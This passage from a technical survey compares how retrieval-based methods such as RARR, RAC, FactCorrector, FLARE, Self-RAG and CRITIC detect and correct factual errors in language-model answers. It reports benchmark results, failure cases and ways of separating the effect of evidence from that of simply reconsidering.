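Searching with the draft's own sentences depended on the web containing similar text. PaLM's answers often read like Wikipedia, so their sentences work well as queries when Wikipedia is in the search results. When Gao and colleagues excluded Wikipedia, the combined score for this method fell from 67.8 to 60.3, while the full system's score fell only from 68.1 to 64.3.

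Searching for a sentence copied from the draft also tends to find text that confirms it. One draft read "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." Searching for that sentence turned up an article that also put California first, so the system had nothing to edit. RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", led to a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California. The table may show the same tendency. With sentence queries, attribution before editing was higher (49.1 against 45.6) and the system made fewer edits. This could be because the search kept returning text that agreed with the draft, but finding better evidence for correct sentences would have the same effect.

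The neutral question probably led RARR to replace a true statement with a false one, since California has long grown far more peaches than South Carolina, which usually comes second. Gao and colleagues, however, present the newer article as the better evidence. A neutral question keeps the draft from influencing the search, but the answer's quality still depends on the pages the search finds. CounterRefine, a later system, deliberately uses the draft in its searches.

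### Edits that go wrong

RARR is strongest on names and numbers. For example, it corrected the songwriter credit for "If She Knew What She Wants" from Henry Roth to Jules Shear. It also made no edits to 90% of the Natural Questions drafts that already had almost complete support.

Some bad edits come from evidence that is accurate but irrelevant. A draft correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows re-runs, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. PaLM had confused where people can watch the series with which network first broadcast it.

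RARR can also correct a fact without correcting the conclusion that depends on it. One StrategyQA question is whether Homer Simpson needs two hands' worth of fingers to count to five. The draft said he has five fingers and concluded that one hand was enough. RARR found an article on cartoon characters with four fingers and changed the text to "Homer Simpson has 4 fingers", but kept the claim that he can count to five on one hand. The edit raised attribution but left the final answer wrong. Gao and colleagues suspect that errors like this one, along with misleading search results, explain the drop in accuracy on StrategyQA. An editor that makes the smallest possible change to one claim has no step for working out what else the change affects.

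The limit on the size of edits creates a similar problem when a whole draft rests on a false premise, because the draft needs rewriting from the start and RARR rejects edits that large. On long explanations PaLM wrote to answer questions from a Reddit forum, automatically scored attribution rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. On summaries of news articles, it fell from 18.3 to 16.9. Many of those articles were about little-known people, and a search for a person's home could return results about someone else with the same name.

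RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Chain-of-Verification often deletes them, which made its lists and biographies more accurate but shorter. RARR avoids losing true statements for lack of evidence, but it also usually keeps invented details that nobody has written about on the web.

### Attribution and truth

A statement has attribution when an identified source supports it, even if the source is wrong. Gao and colleagues avoid calling RARR a fact-checker for this reason. *LaMDA* uses "groundedness" for a similar property, the extent to which a reply contains claims a reader can check against a known source. That definition doesn't require the source to be right either.

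*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a question about who holds an office today, where the retrieved passage names the previous holder. An answer that copies that name has attribution but is false, while an answer that gives the current holder from memory is true but lacks attribution. If a retrieve-and-revise system drafts the current name and finds only the old page, the agreement check will report a conflict, and the edit will make a correct answer wrong while raising its attribution score.

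True claims also often lack a source that supports them. RARR could not support the claim "Video games require electricity", for example, because hardly anyone writes that down and the search returned pages on related topics. Gao and colleagues count a statement as attributed if any one source supports it, even when others contradict it. Medical or legal answers would probably need a stricter rule that also requires that no source contradict the statement.

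A report of sources is useful even when the answer is wrong, because a reader can open a cited page and see, for example, that it is ten years old. But better attribution is not evidence of better accuracy. Experimenters have to measure accuracy by comparing the answers with known correct ones.

### Snippets or full articles

RARR extracts its own snippets from web pages, but a system can instead use the few lines that search engines show under each result. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) compared the two kinds of snippet for correcting summaries rather than answering questions. GPT-4o mini corrected 819 short news summaries using RARR or Chain-of-Verification. The summaries came from a test set whose makers had altered names and details in many of them.

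In the snippet setting, the system read the top five snippets from Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo. In the full-article setting, it downloaded the pages, split them into passages and read the five passages closest in meaning to the query. Another version used only the model's memory, and a fourth used the original news article. These results are for RARR. One model estimated whether the corrected summary supports or contradicts the reference summary, and another graded how factual the corrected summary was.

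| Evidence | Supports the reference (%) | Contradicts it (%) | Factuality grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model's memory) | 45 | 40 | 62 |
| Google, snippets | 40 | 32 | 56 |
| Google, full articles | 24 | 30 | 51 |
| Bing, snippets | 49 | 35 | 60 |
| Bing, full articles | 28 | 32 | 50 |
| DuckDuckGo, snippets | 32 | 40 | 49 |
| DuckDuckGo, full articles | 27 | 32 | 50 |
| Original news article | 47 | 19 | 67 |

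With Google and Bing, snippets did better than full articles on support and factuality. Vladika and colleagues explain that the search engine picks snippets to match the query, while passages from full articles brought loosely related material into the summary. Full articles did not increase contradictions, so they mostly made summaries worse by adding or omitting content. DuckDuckGo's snippets did no better than its full articles.

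Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search, and their best search setting scored higher than correction from memory on overall quality (69 against 65). On factuality, however, RARR with no evidence beat RARR with any of the search engines. The stories date from 2023, so GPT-4o mini's training data may have covered some of them. The errors were also inserted into correct text, and clumsy insertions can be easy to spot without a source. In one summary, the founder of the "triumphant" start-up Ozy Media faces fraud charges over a scheme to "sell" the "thriving" company, which hardly makes sense.

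Even with the original article as evidence, 19% of the edited summaries contradicted the reference by the model's estimate, about half the rate in most of the other settings. Finding the right page mattered more than choosing between snippets and passages, but the editor still made errors of its own. Separately, 25 computer science students at the researchers' university rated corrections of ten summaries, giving RARR 0.68 out of 1 and Chain-of-Verification 0.54. Chain-of-Verification often made summaries much longer.

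### One search and many small checks

RARR is slow because it runs a separate search for every question and a separate check for every snippet. Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, measured how long several correction methods took to produce a biography. RARR took 70 times as long as standard RAG without correction and used 21 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their own method, Retrieval Augmented Correction, took 3.9 times as long as standard RAG and used three times as many tokens.

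RAC saves time by searching once, with the user's question as the query. It splits the draft into atomic facts, which are short statements with one claim each. For a biography of the actor Kang Ji-hwan, these include his date of birth and the year of his debut. The model corrects each fact against the same set of documents, changing the birth date from 12 March 1976 to 20 March 1977 and the debut from 2003 to 2002, and then rewrites the draft to fit the corrected facts. It can check the facts in parallel, and unlike in RARR, one bad correction doesn't affect the next. Because the search query doesn't come from the draft, errors in the draft can't misdirect the search. But the search may return no evidence for a claim that the question doesn't hint at.

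RAC can also correct an answer that a model wrote using the documents. In that case, it adds a step that labels each fact as true, false or not mentioned in the documents, and corrects only the false ones. Li and Flanigan found that this step helps when most of the draft is right, because it avoids needless corrections that introduce errors. It hurts with closed-book drafts because it leaves too many errors uncorrected.

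The table gives the share of facts in the biographies that each person's Wikipedia article supports.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book draft | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Draft corrected by RARR | 79.6 | 91.1 |
| Draft corrected by RAC | 88.2 | 94.7 |
| Standard RAG | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| Standard RAG corrected by RARR | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| Standard RAG corrected by RAC | 93.7 | 92.9 |

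RAC clearly improved the closed-book drafts, while RARR hardly improved them. GPT-3.5 did better when it read the documents before writing than when it wrote first and corrected afterwards, and reading first had a quarter of the delay. For GPT-4o, drafting and then correcting scored two points higher. When a model had already written its answer from the documents, RAC barely improved it, and RARR lowered GPT-3.5's score by about eight points. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, standard RAG raised GPT-4o's score from 71.9% to 82.9%, while RAC raised the closed-book answers to only 73.6%. The LongFact results have wide margins of error because they cover only 100 questions.

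One of the researchers checked 100 of RAC's corrected answers by hand and found that every step had worked in 90. Of the ten failures, four came from wrong search results, and in one the correction itself introduced a new error. GPT-4o had written these answers from documents, so they contained little to correct.

### How many right facts survive

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), from IBM, extends this approach by judging all the facts together, whereas RAC judges each one separately. It searches for evidence on every atomic fact, and a model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each fact and how the passages relate to one another. A probability calculation over this network then gives each fact a probability of being true. The system labels a fact true above 0.5, false below 0.5, and unverified at exactly 0.5. The editor receives the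 false facts with the related passages, corrects them, and drops the unverified ones. The system repeats the process while the score keeps improving.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared FactCorrector with RAC and with a prompt that asked the model to correct the answer from memory. They tested four models and measured precision, the share of facts in an answer that the evidence supports. On explanations of everyday topics from Reddit, correcting from memory raised precision by 17 points on average, RAC by 16 and FactCorrector by 21. On biographies, correcting from memory lowered precision for two of the four models, while RAC and FactCorrector raised it for all four. This fits the distinction between facts out of reach and missing facts, because models have probably read much more about popular topics than about any one person.

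The comparison favours FactCorrector because the program that computes the precision scores also tells it which facts to change. The human evaluation avoids this problem, but it covered only 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 wrong facts and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong facts. It preserved 60.9% of the right ones and failed to preserve 27.7%, with the rest partly preserved or impossible to judge. On average, it fixed about one and a half wrong facts per answer and lost just over one right fact. A lost fact may only be missing from the new answer, so a loss is not the same as a harm, but the reader still loses correct information.

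Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran the correctors on 100 single claims that were already true, each with both supporting and conflicting passages available. A judge model decided whether each "corrected" claim kept its original meaning. FactCorrector preserved the meaning in 87%, 78% or 60% of cases, depending on which of three models did the editing, and RAC's figures were similar (87%, 73% and 77%). Correcting from memory alone preserved the meaning in at most 30% of cases.

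The last question set came from a Reddit forum where historians answer questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the draft answers, which were already good, typically with over 89% of their facts supported. Correcting from memory never improved them, RAC made them slightly worse with two of the four models, and FactCorrector left precision the same or raised it very slightly.

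## How does a model search while it is still writing the answer?

In active retrieval, the system decides when to search and what to search for as it writes, so each sentence can build on what the earlier searches found. If a system edits only finished answers, later sentences may already rest on an earlier error. In the Homer Simpson answer, RARR fixed the number of fingers but left the wrong conclusion. Active retrieval suits long answers because the question rarely indicates everything the answer will need. For example, a search for "Joe Biden" may return plenty about his presidency and nothing about where he studied.

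Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, FLARE (Forward-Looking Active Retrieval), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It needs no extra training, only access to the probability the model assigned to each token it generated.

### Write a sentence, then decide whether to keep it

FLARE begins by searching with the user's question, and the model writes the first sentence from the results. The model then drafts each later sentence using only the question and the answer so far. If every token in the draft has a probability at or above a threshold, FLARE keeps the draft. Otherwise, FLARE turns the draft into a search query, retrieves passages, and has the model rewrite the sentence with those passages in its input.

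Let x be the question, y the answer so far, D the retrieved passages and θ the threshold. LM(...) is the sentence the model writes from the inputs in brackets.

temporary sentence ŝ = LM(x, y)

next sentence = ŝ if every token in ŝ has probability ≥ θ, and LM(D, x, y) otherwise

With θ = 0, no token's probability can fall below the threshold, so FLARE never searches again after the opening search. With θ = 1, it searches for every sentence, since some token nearly always has a probability below 1.

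When a temporary sentence looks doubtful, FLARE uses it only to make the search query and then drops it. The model writes a replacement from the retrieved documents, the question and the answer so far, which amounts to standard RAG one sentence at a time. The model never compares its draft with the evidence. RARR does compare the two, and leaves the draft alone when they agree. FLARE has no such check to protect a correct but low-confidence draft from misleading passages.

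FLARE also never returns to a sentence it has accepted, so a confident mistake goes into the answer unchecked. Jiang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that large models are fairly well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly match how often they are right. But a token can have a low probability just because several wordings would work equally well, and then FLARE searches unnecessarily.

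### Turning a doubtful sentence into a query

Suppose the model's temporary sentence is "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he actually attended the University of Delaware. If FLARE searched for the sentence as written, it could retrieve pages about the wrong university, and the rewrite might repeat the error with a source that seems to support it. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this problem.

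FLARE has two ways to turn a doubtful sentence into a search query. The first masks the doubtful words by deleting every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, and searches for what is left, roughly "Joe Biden attended". The second gives GPT-3.5 Turbo the doubtful phrase and has it write a question that the phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" This is the same idea as RARR's neutral questions.

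On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require two facts from Wikipedia, searching with the whole sentence gave 48.8% exact matches, while masking tokens with a probability below 0.4 gave 51.0%. Jiang and colleagues compared masking with generating search questions on two tasks, and the results were almost identical (45.7% against 46.2% on one, and a tie on the other). Masking is probably the better choice because it needs no extra model call.

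In 2023, the researchers also tried letting GPT-3.5 write its own search commands. Given examples in its prompt, the model could pause before explaining the red in Ghana's flag and search for its meaning. This version scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, well below the 51.0% of the main version. The model issued too few searches, so the researchers raised the probability of the bracket that opens a command. Too many searches disrupted the answer, so they also blocked that bracket for a few tokens after each search.

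### What FLARE gained in 2023

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on at most 500 examples from each of four tasks: 2WikiMultihopQA, StrategyQA, ASQA (long answers to ambiguous questions) and WikiAsp (summaries written from web pages). They ran ASQA a second time with a hint about what made each question ambiguous. The WikiAsp column below shows a model's rating of factual consistency, and the other columns show percentages of exact matches.

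| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | ASQA with hint | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| One search at the start | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens, using the last 16 | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| Search every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 |

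FLARE scored highest on four datasets, but only its lead on 2WikiMultihopQA is large. On ASQA and WikiAsp, it beat searching once by about one point. On StrategyQA, it beat answering without search by 4.4 points, but that is only ten of the 229 test questions and could be chance. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other tasks, short chat replies and open-ended explanations from Reddit.

One experiment tested the value of looking forward by having the system search for every sentence and changing only the query. Searching with the next sentence scored 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 39.0% for the previous sentence. On ASQA with the hint, the scores were 45.9% and 42.5%. One example question is why the founder of the fashion label Versus died. Once the model has written that the founder was Gianni Versace, it needs a page about his death. The previous sentence is about the label,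 while a draft of the next one mentions his death, so the draft makes a better query even if it gets the details wrong.

These figures also suggest that what the model searched for mattered more than when it searched. Searching once at the start scored 39.4%, searching for every sentence with the next one as the query scored 48.8%, and the full method scored 51.0%. Skipping the confident sentences and masking together added only 2.2 points.

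Searching more often helped only up to a point. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy levelled off once FLARE ran searches for more than about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell above 50%, probably because irrelevant passages disrupted reasoning that was already sound. Jiang and colleagues therefore used separate development questions to set the threshold θ, choosing 0.4 for StrategyQA and 0.8 for the other tasks. Anyone who adopts FLARE needs a similar set of questions with known answers to find a good threshold.

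### Better triggers, and a rerun on equal terms

FLARE treats every doubtful token alike, although doubt about "the" matters less than doubt about a date, and its query covers only one sentence. The survey *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2026) traces several later methods to these two weaknesses. DRAGIN ignores common words when looking for doubt. It chooses query words from anywhere in the text using the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers for how strongly each word influences the next. SeaKR estimates doubt from the model's internal states instead of its output. Rowen compares answers across languages and models and searches if they disagree, which fails when a model is consistently wrong.

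Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, reran these methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets and compared them with a much simpler design. In that design, the model answers once from memory, and a single measure of doubt determines whether it searches and answers again. One such measure is maximum entropy, the entropy at the most doubtful point in the draft. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

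The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the known answer. SQuAD has questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, and MuSiQue questions need two or more facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
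| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 1.4–4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 2.1–3.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 | 31.2 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 10.0 | 0.2–1.0 |

FLARE beat a single search on only two of the six sets, one of them 2WikiMultihopQA, where it had also done best in 2023. On TriviaQA, searching every time was worse than never searching. The entropy rule beat both while searching for about one question in five. On the three multi-fact sets, the entropy rule searched almost every time, so it did about as well as always searching.

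DRAGIN did best on the multi-fact questions, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that its measure of uncertainty poorly predicted whether the model could answer from memory. Its advantage therefore probably comes from searching several times with good queries, as in the FLARE experiment, rather than from choosing the right moments to search.

### Training the model to make the decision

A model can also learn when to search. In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues added special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Before each sentence, the model predicts a token for whether to search. If the answer is yes, it retrieves several passages and writes a separate candidate sentence from each. It then predicts further tokens that rate whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and how useful the sentence is. The system keeps the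 candidates with the best scores:

score = probability of the sentence + weighted sum of the relevance, support and usefulness ratings

Each rating is scored as the probability that the model assigns to the best label, such as "fully supported". A user who cares most about attribution can raise the weight on support, or lower the probability of "yes" needed to trigger a search.

Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label thousands of examples, trained a smaller critic model to imitate those labels, and used the critic to insert the special tokens into the training text. GPT-4 judged whether outside documents would help with a request, not whether Llama 2 had learned the fact, so Self-RAG learned mostly which kinds of request call for a search. Even so, it beat ChatGPT and a Llama 2 chat model with retrieval on question answering, reasoning and fact-checking.

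In Search-R1 and similar systems from 2025, the model reasons in writing and can issue a search query at any point. The program runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model then continues reasoning, searches again or answers. These systems use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across seven question sets, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights averaged 13.4% exact matches from memory, 27.0% with standard RAG and 30.3% with Search-R1.

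This reward is the same for a right answer that needed five searches as for one that needed none. The model also gets no credit for noticing that it lacks a fact unless its final answer is right.

### Searching too much and too little

Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured needless searches by having a trained model answer each of its own search queries from memory and the preceding text. The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 could have answered correctly without searching in 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher, a similar system, could have done so in 20.2%.

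Search-R1 made errors in 34% of the steps where it relied on memory instead of searching, and R1-Searcher in 63%. Some of those errors must come from faulty reasoning that no search would have fixed, so the figures overstate how often the models missed a useful search. Still, missed searches look like a bigger problem than needless ones, which mostly waste time and money.

Penalising a model for needless searches can make it miss more of the necessary ones. In *HiPRAG*, a 2025 training method, a Qwen model penalised only for needless searches made them in 4.9% of cases but missed necessary ones in 52.7%. When it was penalised only for missed searches, the rates were 6.6% and 16.9%. *MetaRAG* (2026) aims to reduce both errors by asking the model at each step whether it knows enough and training it to search accordingly.

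Wu, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a right answer only if every token in the model's search queries had a probability above 0.4. This rule treats low probability in a query as a sign of a bad search, while FLARE uses low probability in a sentence as a reason to search. When they continued Search-R1's training, average accuracy was 34.4% with the new rule and 30.9% with the original reward. The new rule also gave fewer errors in steps without a search (34.7% against 42.0%), but needless searches hardly differed (19.9% against 21.1%).

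Commercial products vary widely in how often they search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five of them 200 multiple-choice questions on common knowledge and 200 on news from November 2025, which was probably too recent for their training data. With their vendors' own search tools, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 39 of the news questions (20%) and answered 38 of those correctly. On most of the rest, it chose "not enough information". It was instructed to search only for current or obscure facts, which may have made it search less.

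The two products that searched well were partly reacting to the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the common-knowledge questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each product by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it did not know the answer and failed to act on that. Without a time cue, the two products' score fell from about 0.84 to below 0.6. A system that relies on such cues will tend not to search for an obscure fact from 1950.

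Searching can make a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a set of questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, and the other eight lost 2.5 points on average. With OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy peaked at a limit of about seven searches, but the cost of each correct response kept rising as the researchers raised the limit to 19.

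In long investigations, a system may also search repeatedly without ever reaching the right page, which explains most errors for five of the six agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026).

### Does low confidence mark the right moment?

FLARE's basic assumption has some support in newer models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's adjusted token probabilities strongly predict whether its answer is right, and are the best predictor tested of whether it will decline to answer. However, many commercial models no longer reveal token probabilities, so a system has to ask the model how sure it is.

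Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested this with a method called BeyondUncertainty. The model gives a provisional answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it retrieves up to five passages and asks the question again. The second call doesn't include the provisional answer, so the confidence score only determines whether the system searches, not whether it keeps that answer after retrieving evidence.

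The researchers ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of six sets. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the known answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search for a random selection | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
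| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

In 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set, the confidence policy did better than the random policy, which searched on the same number of questions. The confidence policy also retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always searching, but asking for confidence raised total token use by 28.2%.

Confidence probably doesn't account for all of the gain over always searching. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.5 was never confident enough to skip a search, so the two policies should have given the same results. Yet the confidence policy scored 0.015 higher, close to its average advantage of 0.016. Differences between the prompts or chance variation between runs must explain that gap. The comparison with the random policy has the same weakness, because that policy reuses answers from the other runs. Only three of the 18 differences from always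 searching were statistically significant, and one of those favoured always searching. Gemini on TriviaQA is the clearest example in favour of confidence. It scored 0.756 without searching, 0.742 when it always searched and 0.765 under the confidence policy, which searched for 19% of the questions.

The models' stated confidence was also far too high. GPT-5.5's averaged 85%, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the known ones. Confidence still gave some information about where searching would help. When one question's answer improved with retrieval and another's didn't, the models were less confident about the first roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

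Models may also decide poorly when to seek help. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open-weight models either answer a question or consult an expert for a score penalty. All seven consulted more often when they were less confident. But they still consulted in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model, when the penalty was so high that a right answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer of their own. With no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed how often they consulted by less than six percentage points in either direction. A model maximising its score would have consulted at least 42 percentage points more often.

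You et al. then replaced the models' own choices with a simple rule that picked whichever of the two options had the higher expected score. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models did. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on the particular question, so the improvement came from weighing the gains and losses in score properly.

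Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would not determine when it should search, because the search may return nothing useful. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the need for a search from its usefulness. They had models describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and scored the descriptions' factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the score the model would have had if it had searched only when searching improved its answer.

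| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions, and gained nothing from it. The hindsight figures are somewhat inflated because they always use the better of two answers, which is sometimes better only by chance. With GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or mediocre without it and made 32% of the good ones worse.

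Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's internal state before it searched. For most of the open models, these classifiers predicted whether a search was needed better than the model's own statement did. Letting a classifier decide whether to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79. Classifiers trained to predict whether a search would help were much less reliable, because that also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it.

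## How can we tell whether a gain comes from the evidence or from the second look?

When a model revises an answer after a search, it has its draft and more text in its input. It also does more computation before it answers, and it may receive a fact that its weights don't hold. Any of these differences could raise the score. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to run the same questions several times and change one factor each time.

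### Six ways to run the same questions

The table sets out six conditions, with invented accuracies to show how the comparison works.

| Condition | What the model receives with the question | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Nothing | 50% |
| Reconsideration | Its draft and a request to review it | 52% |
| Neutral passages | Its draft, the request, and text on the topic that lacks the answer | 53% |
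| Evidence with draft | Its draft, the request, and the retrieved passages | 64% |
| Evidence with placeholder | An empty draft, the request, and the same passages | 67% |
| Evidence without draft | The same passages | 66% |

A study that ran only "draft only" and "evidence with draft" would report a gain of 14 points. Two more conditions split that gain into three parts:

effect of the second look = reconsideration − draft only = 2

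effect of extra text = neutral passages − reconsideration = 1

effect of new information = evidence with draft − neutral passages = 11

The placeholder condition shows how the draft's content affects the model's reading of the evidence. The model gets the same request and passages, with the draft replaced by a placeholder that has the form of an answer but no content.

pull of the draft = evidence with draft − evidence with placeholder = −3

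In this example, showing the model its draft lowers the score by three points, presumably because the model sometimes keeps a wrong answer that the passages contradict. The review request raises the score by one point, from 66 to 67. The system would therefore score two points higher if it never showed the model its draft, and an experimenter who skipped the "evidence without draft" condition would miss this.

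For these subtractions to be meaningful, every condition should start from the same saved drafts, because generating new drafts for each condition would add random differences.

The neutral passages also need to be as long as the real evidence, because extra text can help a model even if it carries no information. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking switched off to 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple template-based questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, and the researchers think the model uses the additional tokens for computation. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,000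 tokens of filler and then shrank. The filler stood where the model's reasoning normally goes, so uninformative retrieved text may have a smaller effect, or a harmful one if it distracts the model.

The end of the prompt should stay the same in every condition. In the experiment on invented capitals, Jang and colleagues found that adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which wordings worked. But when a list entry ended in "is" instead of a colon, recall of the capitals rose from 0.2% to 81.4% in the model that had seen facts only as plain statements. A revision prompt could therefore produce a gain just because its ending works better than the first prompt's, not because of the evidence or the review.

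### CRITIC with and without its search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to separate the effect of search from that of reconsideration. A model drafts an answer with step-by-step reasoning and is then asked, "What's the problem with the above answer?" Worked examples in the prompt show it how to check whether an answer is plausible and whether it is true. The model writes search queries, and a tool sends them to Google, opens the top result and returns up to 400 characters of it. The model then writes a critique and a new answer. The cycle repeats up to three times and stops early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row.

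For comparison, Gou and colleagues ran the system with the search tool removed and the prompt unchanged. The model went through the same steps but had to write its own evidence, which looked like search results but contained no new information from outside.

Unlike plain reconsideration, this version has the model write its own evidence. Doing so may bring out a fact the model failed to recall the first time, much as reciting a passage from memory helped PaLM. The model may also invent support for a wrong draft. The text it writes isn't a neutral passage, because it can contain the answer, right or wrong. Still, any gain from this version must come from the model's memory, from the extra attempts or from chance.

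The experiments used two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and the older text-davinci-003, on 500 questions from each of three sets. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model and question set | Draft | Revised without search | Revised with search | Change without search | Added by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
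| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | +0.4 | +7.2 |
| text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 | −2.2 | +8.0 |
| text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 | −0.1 | +5.4 |
| text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 | +1.2 | +3.8 |

On AmbigNQ, revision raised ChatGPT's score by 10.2 points with search and by a third of that, 3.4 points, without it, the largest gain without search in the table. On the same questions, text-davinci-003 gained 5.8 points with search and lost 2.2 without it. Averaged over the six rows, revision raised the score by 6.0 points with search and about 0.6 without it.

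The search engine accounts for most of the gain in these experiments, but the figures are rough. A difference of 3.4 points is 17 questions out of 500. To judge whether it could be due to chance, we would need to know how many answers changed in each direction, and the accuracy scores don't include that. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT scored slightly higher with a majority vote over ten answers from memory (75.4%) than with CRITIC and its search engine (75.1%), so sampling more answers helped about as much as the evidence did.

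The models date from early 2023, and newer ones that think before answering may gain less from either version.

The experiments also had no neutral passages, so the column headed "Added by search" combines every effect of real web text on the model, including any benefit from more text and any help in recalling a fact the model already stored. The researchers did not give the model the same evidence without the draft. The closest comparison is with ReAct, in which the model searches while it reasons and never writes a closed-book draft. ChatGPT scored lower with ReAct than with CRITIC on all three sets, and on TriviaQA its ReAct score (63.7%) was lower than that of its own closed-book draft. But the model ran different searches with ReAct, so the evidence differed as well as the presence of a draft.

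### What the oracle rows can and can't show

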